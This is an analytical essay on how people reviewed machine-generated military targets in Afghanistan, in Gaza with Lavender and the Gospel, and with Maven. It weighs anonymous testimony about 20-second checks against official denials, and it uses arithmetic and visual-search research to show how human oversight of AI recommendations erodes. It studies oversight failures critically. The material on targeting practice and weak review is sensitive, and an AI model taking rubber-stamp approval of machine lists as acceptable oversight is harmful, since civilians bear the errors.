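The public evidence favours Clark, because the man the officers said they had killed was interviewed after the air strike. The officers' confidence is still understandable. They had relied on phone monitoring, with almost no human sources, and if the analysts had merged two men into one file, further phone data would have gone into the same file and seemed to confirm it. Anyone who knew either man could have told the two apart.

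Human sources can also be wrong. Early in the war, a business rival falsely told American forces that Haji Matin, a timber trader in Kunar, was a militant. The Americans bombed his house and killed several members of his family, and he became a formidable insurgent leader. Tips and phone records are most useful when each can reveal errors in the other.

### Operation Haymaker

The fullest figures come from Operation Haymaker, a special operations campaign in Kunar and Nuristan in 2012 and 2013. The Americans turned to drones there to avoid the danger of more ground raids in the mountains, according to Morgan's *How the war in Afghanistan revealed an evolving drone fleet’s mettle*. Air Force specialists stationed with the SEALs at Jalalabad wrote up each proposed strike for Army Ranger commanders at Bagram, who sometimes passed it on to Kabul for final approval.

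The documents that The Intercept published call the death or capture of an intended target a "jackpot". They compare raids with airstrikes over five months of 2012:

| | Missions | Jackpots | Killed | Captured | Success rate on the slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground raids | 27 | 13 | 2 | 61 | 48% |
| Airstrikes | 27 | 19 | 155 | not given | 70% |

The success rate appears to be jackpots divided by missions. By that measure, airstrikes did better than raids, and a strike that killed only its target counted the same as one that also killed nine companions. It is unclear whether the 155 deaths include the 19 jackpots, but either way nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets.

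The table shows that the campaign killed many people whom no reviewer had assessed by name. It does not show that nine in ten of those killed were civilians, since some of the companions were probably fighters. Nor does it show that the list was 90 per cent wrong, since it has no information about whether the names on the list belonged there. The Intercept's source, who had worked on such missions, said that the military labelled a dead man of fighting age an enemy unless evidence showed otherwise. Clark raised the same issue as a legal question after Takhar, asking whether being near a listed person was enough to turn a presumed civilian into an assumed combatant. US special operations command in Afghanistan declined to comment on Haymaker because the campaign was still classified.

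Officers who took part described a more careful process to Morgan. They said drones followed a man for hours, and crews waited until he was alone on a trail or had wandered away from a meeting. That is hard to reconcile with an average of nearly six deaths per airstrike, although a few attacks on large groups could account for much of that average.

The military was also losing its means of checking whom its strikes had killed. When American troops had outposts in the valleys, a patrol could sometimes reach the site of a strike within hours, photograph what was there and talk to the families. By the end of 2012 only one outpost remained in the Pech valley, a centre of the campaign, and a year later there was none. After a strike in September 2013, the US military acknowledged killing three civilians, but a cleric whom the Afghan president had sent to investigate was convinced that it had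 killed more.

### Which problems need a learned model?

None of these accounts attributes the choice of targets to machine learning, although the Afghan campaigns relied heavily on phone-tracking software. If an army that uses a target recommendation system also sets quotas, counts the dead as enemies by default, or checks a file against the database it came from, the software did not create those practices, and removing it would not end them.

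Nothing in the record of Belgrade or Haymaker, however, shows anyone reviewing a planned target in seconds, and the reviewers there failed with far more time than that. Commanders could not easily have forced such a pace, because people had to produce the files. NATO's target file grew by about ten entries a day during the Kosovo war, when the alliance badly wanted more. The figure of 5,000 targets a day that Manson gives for Maven may count something looser than a full entry, but even a tenth of it would be about fifty times NATO's rate. Phoenix officials who were short of their quota had to find another suspect or invent one, whereas an officer with a scored list of a whole population can get more targets by lowering the threshold.

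The navigation technique behind the Belgrade error produced only one wrong nomination, whereas a learned model can repeat a mistake across a whole list of targets. Investigators could also ask the officer afterwards how the location had been found.

The software and the demand for more targets will usually come together, because an army often buys the software to get more targets. A clean test would compare catch rates in one army before and after it adopted the software, with the demand for targets unchanged, but such a case will be hard to find.

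## How were machine-generated targets reviewed in Gaza?

The war in Gaza comes closest to such a test, because the Israeli military had an established way of approving targets before it began relying heavily on software. But too much changed at once for a clean comparison. The Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel. According to officers who served in the following weeks, commanders responded by using the software far more widely, loosening the rules on evidence and civilian deaths, and demanding many more targets. The military denies much of this.

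Public knowledge of the review comes mainly from two press investigations, which rely heavily on anonymous testimony, and from the military's replies. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

### What the software proposes

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical sites as targets. A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald carried in December 2024, describes it as an umbrella program that combines the predictions of hundreds of smaller algorithms, which draw on intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. Engineers trained one of these algorithms to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas militants used to hide the digging for buried rockets. An analyst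 can look at the same photograph and judge whether the fabric is there. Human Rights Watch (2024) also lists the family homes of suspected militants among the Gospel's targets. These suggestions are harder to check because the case for attacking a home depends on whether somebody has identified the militant correctly.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the news outlet Local Call, reported that the Lavender program gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the score, and so can frequently changing phones or addresses.

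Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program is trained on data about known militants and a much larger number of unclassified people. Because the unclassified people include both civilians and undiscovered militants, the data alone cannot show how many of the new suspects were wrongly identified, and someone has to investigate them to find out.

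The war probably made the scores less reliable. An officer told +972 that Palestinians change phones all the time in wartime, and once the bombing had displaced most of the population, a new address no longer indicated anything. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training examples of Hamas operatives included civil defence workers. Training on those examples would tend to make the model flag other civil defence workers.

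A third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracks the phones of people officers have already marked as targets and sends an alert when one of them arrives at a location, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details.

In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a machine-learning tool that the unit had used in Gaza in 2021 to find new terrorists, and said the unit ranked the results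 and set a threshold. The tool may not have been Lavender, but it was the kind of software that the military later denied using.

### From suggestion to approved target

Before the war, targets entered the target bank slowly. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated the target, according to people who spoke to the Post. Officers told +972 Magazine that the military had allowed only senior militants to be attacked in their homes. There were a few dozen, and for each an officer had to prove the man's rank, find his house and establish when he was home.

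Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the software produced 100 a day. That is about 700 times as many. Kohavi had long championed the technology and was boasting about it. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 100 would have passed the old two-source test.

IDF (2024), the military's public account, last updated in October 2026, describes the Gospel and Lavender as aids that suggest where an analyst should look. According to this account, the analyst must independently examine the basis of a suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then decides on the strike after weighing its military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. Nobody may identify a target from either tool alone, however accurate it is. Tal Mimran,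 a former legal adviser to the military, similarly wrote that commanders may disregard the Gospel's recommendations (quoted by AFCEA).

An analyst who followed these rules with enough time would give each target a substantive review. The military also argues that the tools reduce errors because they show analysts more of the relevant intelligence. This is plausible if analysts use the time they save for checking. Mimran, who thinks Western armies must adopt such tools, told the Post that the tools had transformed the pace of targeting but not its quality.

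The official account is almost entirely about what the procedures require. It gives no figures for how long analysts spent on a target in 2023, how many suggestions they rejected or how often anyone broke the rules.

### Seconds, minutes or hours?

Six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war described a much weaker check to +972 Magazine. They said that about two weeks into the war, the military gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, after a manual check of a sample suggested that 90 per cent of the names were right. After that, officers were in effect expected to treat a name on the list as an order. For alleged junior militants, the only check on identity was whether the target was male. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., did dozens of these checks a day and spent about 20 seconds on each, because it doesn't take long to tell a man's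 voice from a woman's. B. described the human contribution as nothing more than a stamp of approval.

Checking that a target was male made some sense, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings and a woman's name on the list was probably the software's mistake. But the check could miss every man who was wrongly listed. It could not catch the mistake that B. thought most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The voice on the phone is still male, so the tracking software follows the phone to the wrong house and an officer receives an alert that the target has come home.

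The 20 seconds covered only one step for one class of target. Someone still had to examine the expected civilian deaths before the air force bombed the house. Another officer defended the lack of checks on junior militants, saying that verification was worth an officer's time only for senior commanders.

The investigation's other well-known figure, 37,000, is the number of people Lavender had marked as suspected militants, according to four of the officers. It does not show how many people were reviewed or killed. B. called it a peak and said the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. The military denies that such a kill list existed.

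The Post, drawing on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war, and that vetting a suggestion from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, soldiers needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender. Two people said that the military cut this to one when the war began. One soldier described poorly trained troops in the Gaza division who attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times soldiers had to confirm only that the target was male.

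| | +972 Magazine | The Post | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Six intelligence officers | More than a dozen people, and documents | Official procedures |
| Time per target | About 20 seconds for alleged juniors, from one officer | Three minutes to five hours | No figure |
| Evidence required beyond Lavender | That the target was male | Two human-derived items, then one, sometimes none | Independent examination by an analyst |
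| Civilian deaths allowed | 15 or 20 per alleged junior, with changes over time | About 15 per low-level member | Case-by-case assessment |

In all three accounts, software suggests targets and a person approves them. The review times in the two press accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the Post's range covers both programs, and presumably targets from tunnels to brigade commanders, while B. was talking only about alleged junior militants. Still, the shortest time in the Post's range is nine times as long as B.'s, so some of the difference is probably real and may come from different units or different weeks.

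The investigations conflict more sharply with the military, which says an analyst independently examines every target. People in both investigations say that for some targets nobody did. The military also says Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives, but that doesn't settle the disagreement, because the officers complained that people treated an unconfirmed list as confirmed.

Kahn and colleagues, one of whom works at West Point, side with the military on one point. They write that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. They argue this in a footnote that cites only the Post's investigation. The investigation gives them some support, since a minimum of three minutes would mean that a 20-second glance was not the general rule at the target centre. But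 it also reports male-only checks and attacks with no corroboration, so it can't show that B. was wrong about B.'s own work. Their claim about the commanders is better supported, but it doesn't rule out hurried review, since +972's sources also said that the military had set the thresholds and waived the checks.

### What the later checks could catch

Testimony in the Post gives reasons to doubt that senior officers or collateral damage estimates reliably stopped bad strikes when an analyst's check was weak.

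Senior commanders received reports that did not show which findings came from algorithms and which from human sources. An analyst could double-click to see the information behind a prediction, but one former senior official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew the difference. The distinction mattered because an internal audit had found that some of the software for processing Arabic missed important slang. For example, it could not tell when Hamas operatives were using the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, as they often did. A commander who knew that a finding came from such software might have asked an Arabic speaker to look at the original. But Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists before the war, and according to two former military leaders, it had also lost some of its tradition of letting junior analysts take their doubts directly to top commanders.

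The collateral damage estimate could be crude too. A soldier told the Post that, in a bombing campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts used phone signals to estimate how many people were still in a district, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

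Suppose that a district normally has 1,000 residents and that phone signals suggest 200 remain. The formula gives 20 per cent, so every building in the district gets a green light, even if all 200 people are sheltering in three of them. The formula also does not count young children, who have no phones, or anyone whose battery has run out, which was common after Israel cut the power lines to Gaza. The soldier thought that the military might otherwise have called people to check whether they were at home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

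Data that Human Rights Watch found in May 2024 lends some support to this part of the testimony. The military had apparently put the data online by mistake, in the source code of its evacuation website. It included population figures, civilian movements and a running count of attacks for each of 620 blocks of Gaza, and the population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for, but the data appeared to be connected with monitoring the evacuation and projecting civilian harm.

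### How far to trust anonymous officers

Describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, as the Post points out, so the officers had good reason to withhold their names. But readers cannot check the officers' rank, access or motives, or whether the same people spoke to several journalists.

*Expedient or Reckless?*, by the war crimes researcher Elliott, suggests that the rival accounts are compatible, because the military describes how the process should work while the officers describe what people did under pressure. Elliott also notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second review. In a comment below the article, Cox, a former US military lawyer, objects that anonymous sources may be biased or badly informed and that Elliott treats their claims as fact. Cox thinks it just as reasonable to conclude that the military cares about the law and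 uses the technology to comply with it.

Elliott's explanation fits the evidence better. Both press investigations describe reviewers checking only that a target was male, looser rules on evidence, and a limit of about 15 civilian deaths for a low-level militant. The Post took that limit from the Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, which had collected its own testimony from soldiers. Several of the officers were also describing their own conduct, and some defended it, so not all of them were speaking as critics.

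This kind of testimony can show that a practice existed, but it is much weaker evidence of how common it was. B. could not have known how long hundreds of other people spent on each name. The military could measure this with logs from its own software, but it has not published any.

The officers also disagree about dates. The sweeping approval reportedly came about two weeks into the war. An officer whom the magazine calls E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. But according to another source, officers began putting everyone marked by Lavender into the tracking software only a few weeks later, after Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. Depending on which account is right, the automatic use of the lists may have ended almost as soon as it began, or it could have affected many more people.

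An essay in the London Review of Books includes interviews with intelligence veterans under changed names. One of them, a reservist called David, had joined a surveillance unit that the military turned into a targeting unit as soon as the war began. Many of the people it had been watching had no part in Hamas's military operations, but the unit now saw them as possible targets. David said that the unit lowered its standards because its commander wanted to show results. His account is new evidence from another part of the intelligence service. The essay also mentions that targets were signed off in 20 seconds, but it credits whistleblowers who had spoken to other reporters, so it does not corroborate B.'s figure. It also describes the 20 seconds as the time commanders had, whereas B. was an intelligence officer checking names.

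Official statements since then have done little to settle how carefully people checked the targets. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) quotes a United Nations special rapporteur, who said in June 2025 that the Israeli military had developed Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" to process data and generate lists of targets. That account contradicts the military's description of Lavender, but it doesn't establish whether an analyst spent 20 seconds or an hour on each name. In its October 2026 update, the military still called it completely false that AI had selected targets autonomously. That denial does not quite address the officers' claim, which was that a person approved each target but hardly looked at it.

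### Deference, looser rules and the demand for targets

Deference to the software explains part of what the officers described. B. said they checked its results more carefully at first and stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time. Grief also contributed to their trust, since many of them had lost someone on 7 October. B. had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That view had some basis, because a grieving analyst may also be a poor judge of who is a militant.

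But officers reportedly deferred mostly as a matter of policy rather than from automation bias, since their superiors expected them to treat the list as an order. The senior commanders who read unlabelled reports did not know which findings had come from a machine, so they can hardly have been deferring to one.

The rules on civilian deaths were separate from the identity check. If Lavender correctly identified a junior militant and the rules allowed 15 civilian deaths, even a perfect identity check would not have saved his family. B. said that the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks very difficult because whole families were often at home, and that the military then raised it again. The military denies using blanket limits, but if B. is right, people could speed up or slow down the bombing by changing the limit, without changing the software.

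In earlier wars, the Israeli air force had run out of known targets after a few weeks, and the government announced a targeting directorate in 2019 to build up a bank of targets in advance, according to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*. The bank still ran low. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. Analysts had previously found 50 targets a year, and at that rate they would have needed more than four centuries to find that many new ones.

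B. said that superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets, and that on days when no one scored high enough, they attacked at a lower threshold. Under a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. Another officer noticed that the number of attacks had dropped and added about 1,200 people to the tracking system without asking a superior.

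An essay from the Carnegie Endowment distinguishes how such tools shape people's responses to a recommendation from how they increase the number of lawful targets an army can find. Better review would mainly help with the first problem. A careful analyst might remove the police officers and the men with borrowed phones from the list, but thousands of correctly identified junior militants would remain, most of them at home with their families.

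If the officers' accounts are broadly right, commanders' decisions did more damage than any individual's excessive trust in a machine. The military chose to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target regardless of rank, and it chose how much evidence to require and how many civilian deaths to accept. If it had kept the old two-source rule, analysts would have had a long queue of Lavender's names to investigate. But without Lavender or something like it, commanders could have approved the same policy and still lacked most of the names, because the military had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and, as B. said, did not know who they were.

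## What happens to review when recommendations multiply?

The review hours an army needs equal the number of nominations multiplied by the time spent on each. If nominations increase and staff does not, reviewers have to spend less time on each one or leave some waiting. Kohavi's figures for Gaza imply about 700 times as many new targets as before. At that rate, a team that used to spend a 40-hour week on each target would have about three and a half minutes for each.

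### How long would 37,000 names take?

The press reports on Gaza give enough figures for a rough version of this calculation. The 37,000 names and the 20 seconds come from +972 Magazine, and the 300 soldiers and the range of three minutes to five hours come from the Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald. The table adds one hour as a middle case.

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Work for each of 300 people |
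|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | about 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 123 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours |

This calculation can give only a sense of scale. Its figures come from different reports and may not be compatible. Officers did not review every name, the list kept changing, and the 300 soldiers also had to vet the Gospel's suggestions. The calculation also assumes one reviewer per name and leaves out any later check on whether a family has moved.

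At three minutes a name, 300 people could have gone through the whole list in one shift. At an hour a name, they would have needed about 15 eight-hour shifts each. At five hours a name, they would have needed 77 shifts each, which is too slow for a war, though about 770 people could have finished in 30 days.

An army also doesn't need to review targets faster than it attacks them. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian, calculated that Israeli forces were hitting roughly two targets a minute at the height of the bombing, the NZ Herald reports. If 100 of the 300 soldiers were on duty, they had 50 minutes of staff time for each target hit. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could have reviewed every target hit in 40 minutes of each hour. Even if B.'s dozens of checks a day came to 90, they took only half an hour.

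Spending only 20 seconds on a name therefore looks mostly like a choice. *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) summarises testimony that officers spent only seconds on each name because the list was so long and most of the people on it mattered so little. The arithmetic gives little support to the length of the list as a reason, and the other reason is a judgment about whose case deserved an analyst's time.

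An Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. That may be right if review means a proper investigation, because not everyone in a target centre can do one. If only 30 of the 300 could judge an intercepted Arabic conversation, spending an hour on each name would take each of them about 154 shifts. By October 2023, 60 per cent of Unit 8200's staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice as many as a decade earlier, and the unit had cut its Arabic specialists. So the shortage of qualified reviewers was probably real, but commanders had helped to create it and could also have responded by attacking fewer people.

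### Review becomes the bottleneck

Software can speed up the search for targets much more than it speeds up the checking. A former Israeli officer told the Post that image-recognition tools had cut a week of work to 30 minutes. Suppose an analyst needed 40 hours to find a target and five more to check it, so that checking was 11 per cent of the work. If software cuts the search to half an hour, checking becomes 91 per cent of the work, and output rises only about eightfold. To raise output much further, the same staff would have to shorten the check.

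Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, had argued in a book that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in wartime, according to the NZ Herald. Much of that bottleneck was slow searching, but some of it was people checking nominations, and slow checking at least limits how many wrong ones can get through in a day.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are bad at finding things that seldom appear, even when they have time to look. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues tested this with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed the item they were looking for 7 per cent of the time when it appeared in half the images, and 30 per cent of the time when it appeared in only 1 per cent of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). The usual explanation is that when the item is rare, people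 give up the search sooner and become less willing to say they have found something.

Training doesn't remove the effect. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes slipping 100 cases, half of them with cancer, into a Boston hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers, while a group who read all 100 cases in one session missed 12 per cent.

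If Lavender was right nine times in ten, wrong names were rare enough that reviewers might miss many of them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40 per cent or more of items that appear in a tenth of cases or fewer. Each particular kind of mistake, such as a borrowed phone or a shared name, would be rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game with 78 illegal items, in which players spotted 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

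A more accurate machine can reduce the number of mistakes that get past review, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose there are 10,000 nominations and reviewers miss errors at the 2005 rates, which come from pictures of luggage and may not carry over to target files. If half the nominations are wrong, reviewers miss 7 per cent of 5,000 errors, and 350 get through. If 1 per cent are wrong, they miss 30 per cent of 100 errors, and 30 get through. But if the army responds to the better software by nominating twelve times as many targets, 360 mistakes get through, slightly more than with the less accurate software.

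Attention also drifts during long runs with nothing to find. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, and after a quarter of the displays asked whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. But Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decline in attention seen in laboratories may not occur among professionals reading mammograms, who know what a missed cancer can do. Targeting officers also know the stakes, but they are under orders to find militants and have to look for reasons not to target someone, whereas radiologists are looking for the cancer that motivates their search.

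Long runs of correct proposals also make checking seem less worthwhile. If thoroughly checking one proposal takes an hour and always reveals any error, a reviewer finds an error every 10 hours on average when 10 per cent of the list is wrong, and every 100 hours when 1 per cent is wrong. Each error would do as much harm on either list.

Telling people to slow down or try harder may not fix this. Kunar and colleagues report that slowing people's responses in experiments did little to reduce misses. In one of their own experiments, they falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40 per cent of the cancers in a set of mammograms. These participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and they were no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. A reprimand might likewise make target reviewers reject more nominations, both correct and incorrect.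 Short bursts in which the usually rare items appear often, with honest feedback, have worked better, which is one argument for testing reviewers with planted errors.

### Nothing to test

A gun in a suitcase is at least visible in the X-ray, but a reviewer who sees a name and a score of 87 has nothing comparable to search for. A check is informative only if its result tends to differ between right and wrong names. Suppose that a list of 1,000 names has 100 wrong ones, five of them women. Checking that every target is male removes the five women and leaves 95 errors among 995 names, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 9.5. Spending an hour on the same check would not lower it further.

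Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied people under similar time pressure but with much lower stakes. They gave 12 experienced graders 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had marked, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Most began by regrading everything, but afterwards called this unachievable and thought it better to skim or check a subset. They also wanted to see the AI's reasoning and confidence, and one said they would start with the answers the AI was least confident about.

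These graders could see the students' answers and a model solution, which is far more information than a score. Reviewing low-confidence cases first is sensible only if the machine tends to give low confidence scores to the cases it gets wrong. Any civil defence workers whom Lavender flagged because of its training examples could have received high scores, and this order would have put them at the back of the queue.

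Explanations from the software may help less than the graders hoped. Wood and Rebera point out that even an expert who could understand a model in principle may be unable to trace its many connections in practice, and that developers may retrain it before anyone finishes. They suggest that operators can instead get to know a system as a handler knows an animal, by learning the signs that it is near its limits. This seems right when operators see the results, but targeting officers often don't.

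### Several readers of one file

The evidence for adding reviewers is mixed, even in breast screening, which often uses two readers. Kunar and colleagues say that having two people search the same image reduced the rare-item effect, while *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that two searchers working together did not improve detection. The findings may differ because of whether the two people searched separately or together.

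A second reviewer can catch an error that the first overlooked only if the error is visible. Suppose that half of all wrong nominations contain a visible mistake, such as a photograph of the wrong man, and the other half look correct because an analyst attached the wrong name to a phone. Suppose also that each reviewer catches 70 per cent of the visible mistakes and none of the hidden ones. One reviewer then misses 65 per cent of all errors. Three reviewers working independently miss 51 per cent, and adding more reviewers cannot bring that below 50 per cent. If one of the three telephones someone who knows the man, and such calls reveal 40 per cent of the hidden mistakes, the share missed drops to about 31 per cent.

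In practice, reviewers often rely on a colleague's signature, as they did in the Belgrade case, when they had three weeks. More recommendations make this more tempting and add pressure to shorten the slowest part of the review, usually the search for outside evidence. The Israeli military reportedly halved its requirement for human-derived intelligence, which saved time but gave up some of the evidence that did not depend on Lavender.

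A second piece of software can give false comfort in the same way. According to the NZ Herald, Israeli soldiers obtained live photographs of people in their homes and used face recognition to match them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether these people were still active members.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

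American officers have presented Maven as a way to do the same work with far fewer people. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) follows the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps as it developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which drew on more than 2,000 staff. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history.

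The comparison has outlasted the circumstances behind it. Kahn and colleagues still used it in May 2026, after US forces had used Maven against Iran, though they describe a hundredfold cut in time and Probasco describes one in staff. The newer figures, such as the 5,000 targets a day that Manson reported, measure output. Maven has also become permanent. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) notes the Pentagon's decision to make it a formal program of record.

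Many of the other 1,980 people may have done little checking. Without Maven, Probasco writes, staff had to collect the data, process it, seek permission and match weapons to targets by hand, with plenty of room for error. Maven highlights images for analysts and passes requests along the chain of command. A clerk who retypes coordinates can get them wrong, so there is no reason to keep that step. But people who handle a file for routine reasons sometimes notice problems. The intelligence officer who nearly stopped the Belgrade bombing had no role in nominating the target, and a cell of 20 has fewer people who might happen to know the building.

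The exercises do not show how much checking was lost. They ranged from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets, and General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. Targeting could remain as efficient while reviewers caught a smaller share of errors. Probasco left out the details of how soldiers use Maven because it was still in operation. One episode does favour the small team. Soldiers who could see the images and call engineers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it.

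Army leaders also hoped that Maven would help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Probasco does not say how many people would share that work. In a cell of 20, each person would have to make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If every decision needed three people, each could spend only 24 seconds on it. A staff of 2,000 would have two person-hours for each decision.

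### Where the saved time goes

Automation could also improve review. Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a resource that tiredness and overload can use up. They imagine a commander who can handle the present threat but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. Handing some of the analysis to software, even software nobody fully understands, may be the responsible choice if it saves the commander's judgment for harder decisions.

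Suppose a team has 100 target nominations and 100 hours to review them. Without help, it gives each an hour. If software can reliably pick out the 80 straightforward cases, the team can spend 15 minutes on each of those and four hours on each of the other 20. This depends on the software sorting the cases correctly, so reviewers would still need to examine some of the supposedly easy ones thoroughly. It also depends on the commander not responding to a successful review by sending another 300 nominations.

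An army can organize the work so that it produces targets only as fast as people can build the case for each one. RUSI describes one possible arrangement, in which software marks areas that deserve attention and humans create the actual target. Analysts would still work faster than before. The Israeli military officially describes its own procedures in similar terms.

In the published accounts, however, Israeli commanders mostly used the saved time to attack more targets, and the 18th Airborne Corps mostly used it to manage with fewer people. One person told the Post that halving the intelligence work at the start of the war was acceptable, but that "they sometimes cut all the work". To prevent this, a commander could set a minimum review time per nomination and let that limit the number of targets. With 100 qualified reviewers working eight-hour shifts and spending at least two hours on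 each nomination, the limit would be 400 nominations a day, however many the software proposed.

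## Can checking a sample replace checking each target?

An army that does not want review to slow its attacks can check a few nominations thoroughly and rely on the result for all the others. According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli military did this with Lavender, which scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a "random sample of several hundred targets selected by the AI system". They found "90 percent accuracy in identifying an individual's affiliation with Hamas", and the military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name. "Mistakes were treated statistically," said one source who had used the program. Officers believed it was right often enough overall, even if they didn't know whether it was right about a particular man.

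The military denies that its officers may approve targets this way, and the IDF's published procedures require an analyst to examine every suggestion. The military also says that it regularly verifies the data in Lavender, which it calls a database, but it does not explain how or give an error rate. Neither this account nor the shorter IDF reply to The Guardian mentions a sample. Checking several hundred records would be an ordinary way to verify a database, so the check could have happened even if the military's description of Lavender is right. The main disagreement is about what the military allowed officers to do after the check. The evidence for the sample is anonymous testimony that does not explain how staff selected the names or what they checked them against.

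### What 300 names can show

A random sample is a good way to estimate an average. Suppose staff checked 300 names and found 270 right. The standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300, or about 1.7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 86.6 to 93.4 per cent. About 95 of every 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true figure. A sample of 300 gives nearly the same precision for a list of 5,000 names as for one of 37,000. To halve the margin of error, staff would have to check 1,200 names.

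If 10 per cent of Lavender's 37,000 names were wrong, that would be 3,700 people, with an interval of about 2,450 to 4,950. The check would have identified only 30 of them. The rest would have stayed on the list, indistinguishable from the more than 33,000 correct names. Even if all 300 names in the sample had been right, the true error rate could still have been as high as 1 per cent, or 370 people.

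A 90 per cent chance of being right is a fair estimate for a name when the officer knows nothing else about it, but officers often knew more or could have found out more. For a woman on the list, the chance was close to zero, which is why officers reportedly rejected women. The average was also a poor guide for a man who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. +972's sources mentioned both as causes of error, and an officer who looked into the man's case might have discovered either.

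### Why the true accuracy could be lower

The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that staff checked the wrong thing. "Affiliation with Hamas" may have been the wrong thing to check. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so a checker could have counted a police officer or a civil defence worker as a correct result. If 30 of the 270 names that passed were such people, Lavender's accuracy in identifying members of the armed wing would have been only 80 per cent.

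One of +972's sources called the boundary of who counts as a Hamas operative vague, asking whether it includes someone who helps Hamas without a salary or who has left it. Human Rights Watch worries that Israel's official definitions are too broad. In the West Bank, the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups, and software trained on such broad definitions would flag more civilians.

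The checkers may also have relied on the same data as the program. If 20 per cent of the names were wrong, but the checkers read the same phone records as Lavender and noticed only half of the errors, they would have reported 90 per cent accuracy. On a list of 37,000, they would have expected 3,700 wrong names when there were 7,400. A bigger sample would not have helped, because they would still have missed half of the errors. They needed evidence that the program had not used, such as a captured membership roll or somebody who knew the man. Checkers can also make the software look less accurate than it is, by wrongly rejecting real militants about whom they have little information.

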